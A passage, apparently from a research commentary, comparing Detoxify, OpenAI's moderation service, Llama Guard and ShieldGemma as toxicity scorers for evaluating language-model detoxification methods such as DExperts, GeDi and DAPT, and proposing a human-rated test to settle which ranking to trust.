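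- Detoxify is open, so a researcher can keep using one version. But it learned from three Jigsaw competitions and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Its own documentation warns that it rates swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, so drift could return.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take their definition of harm from a written prompt. Two teams with different prompts would measure different things.

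Detoxify would also make the circularity worse for DExperts and Goodtriever, which may have learned from the very same comments.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend human ratings where possible, or open classifiers that researchers have calibrated, and full disclosure of the prompt and settings whenever a language model acts as judge. They assess the candidate scorers but don't test them. For detoxification, the most useful test would be to score the published continuations of DExperts, GeDi and DAPT with each candidate and have people rate a sample that includes many high scores. If the candidates ranked the detoxification methods differently, the human ratings would show which ranking to believe.
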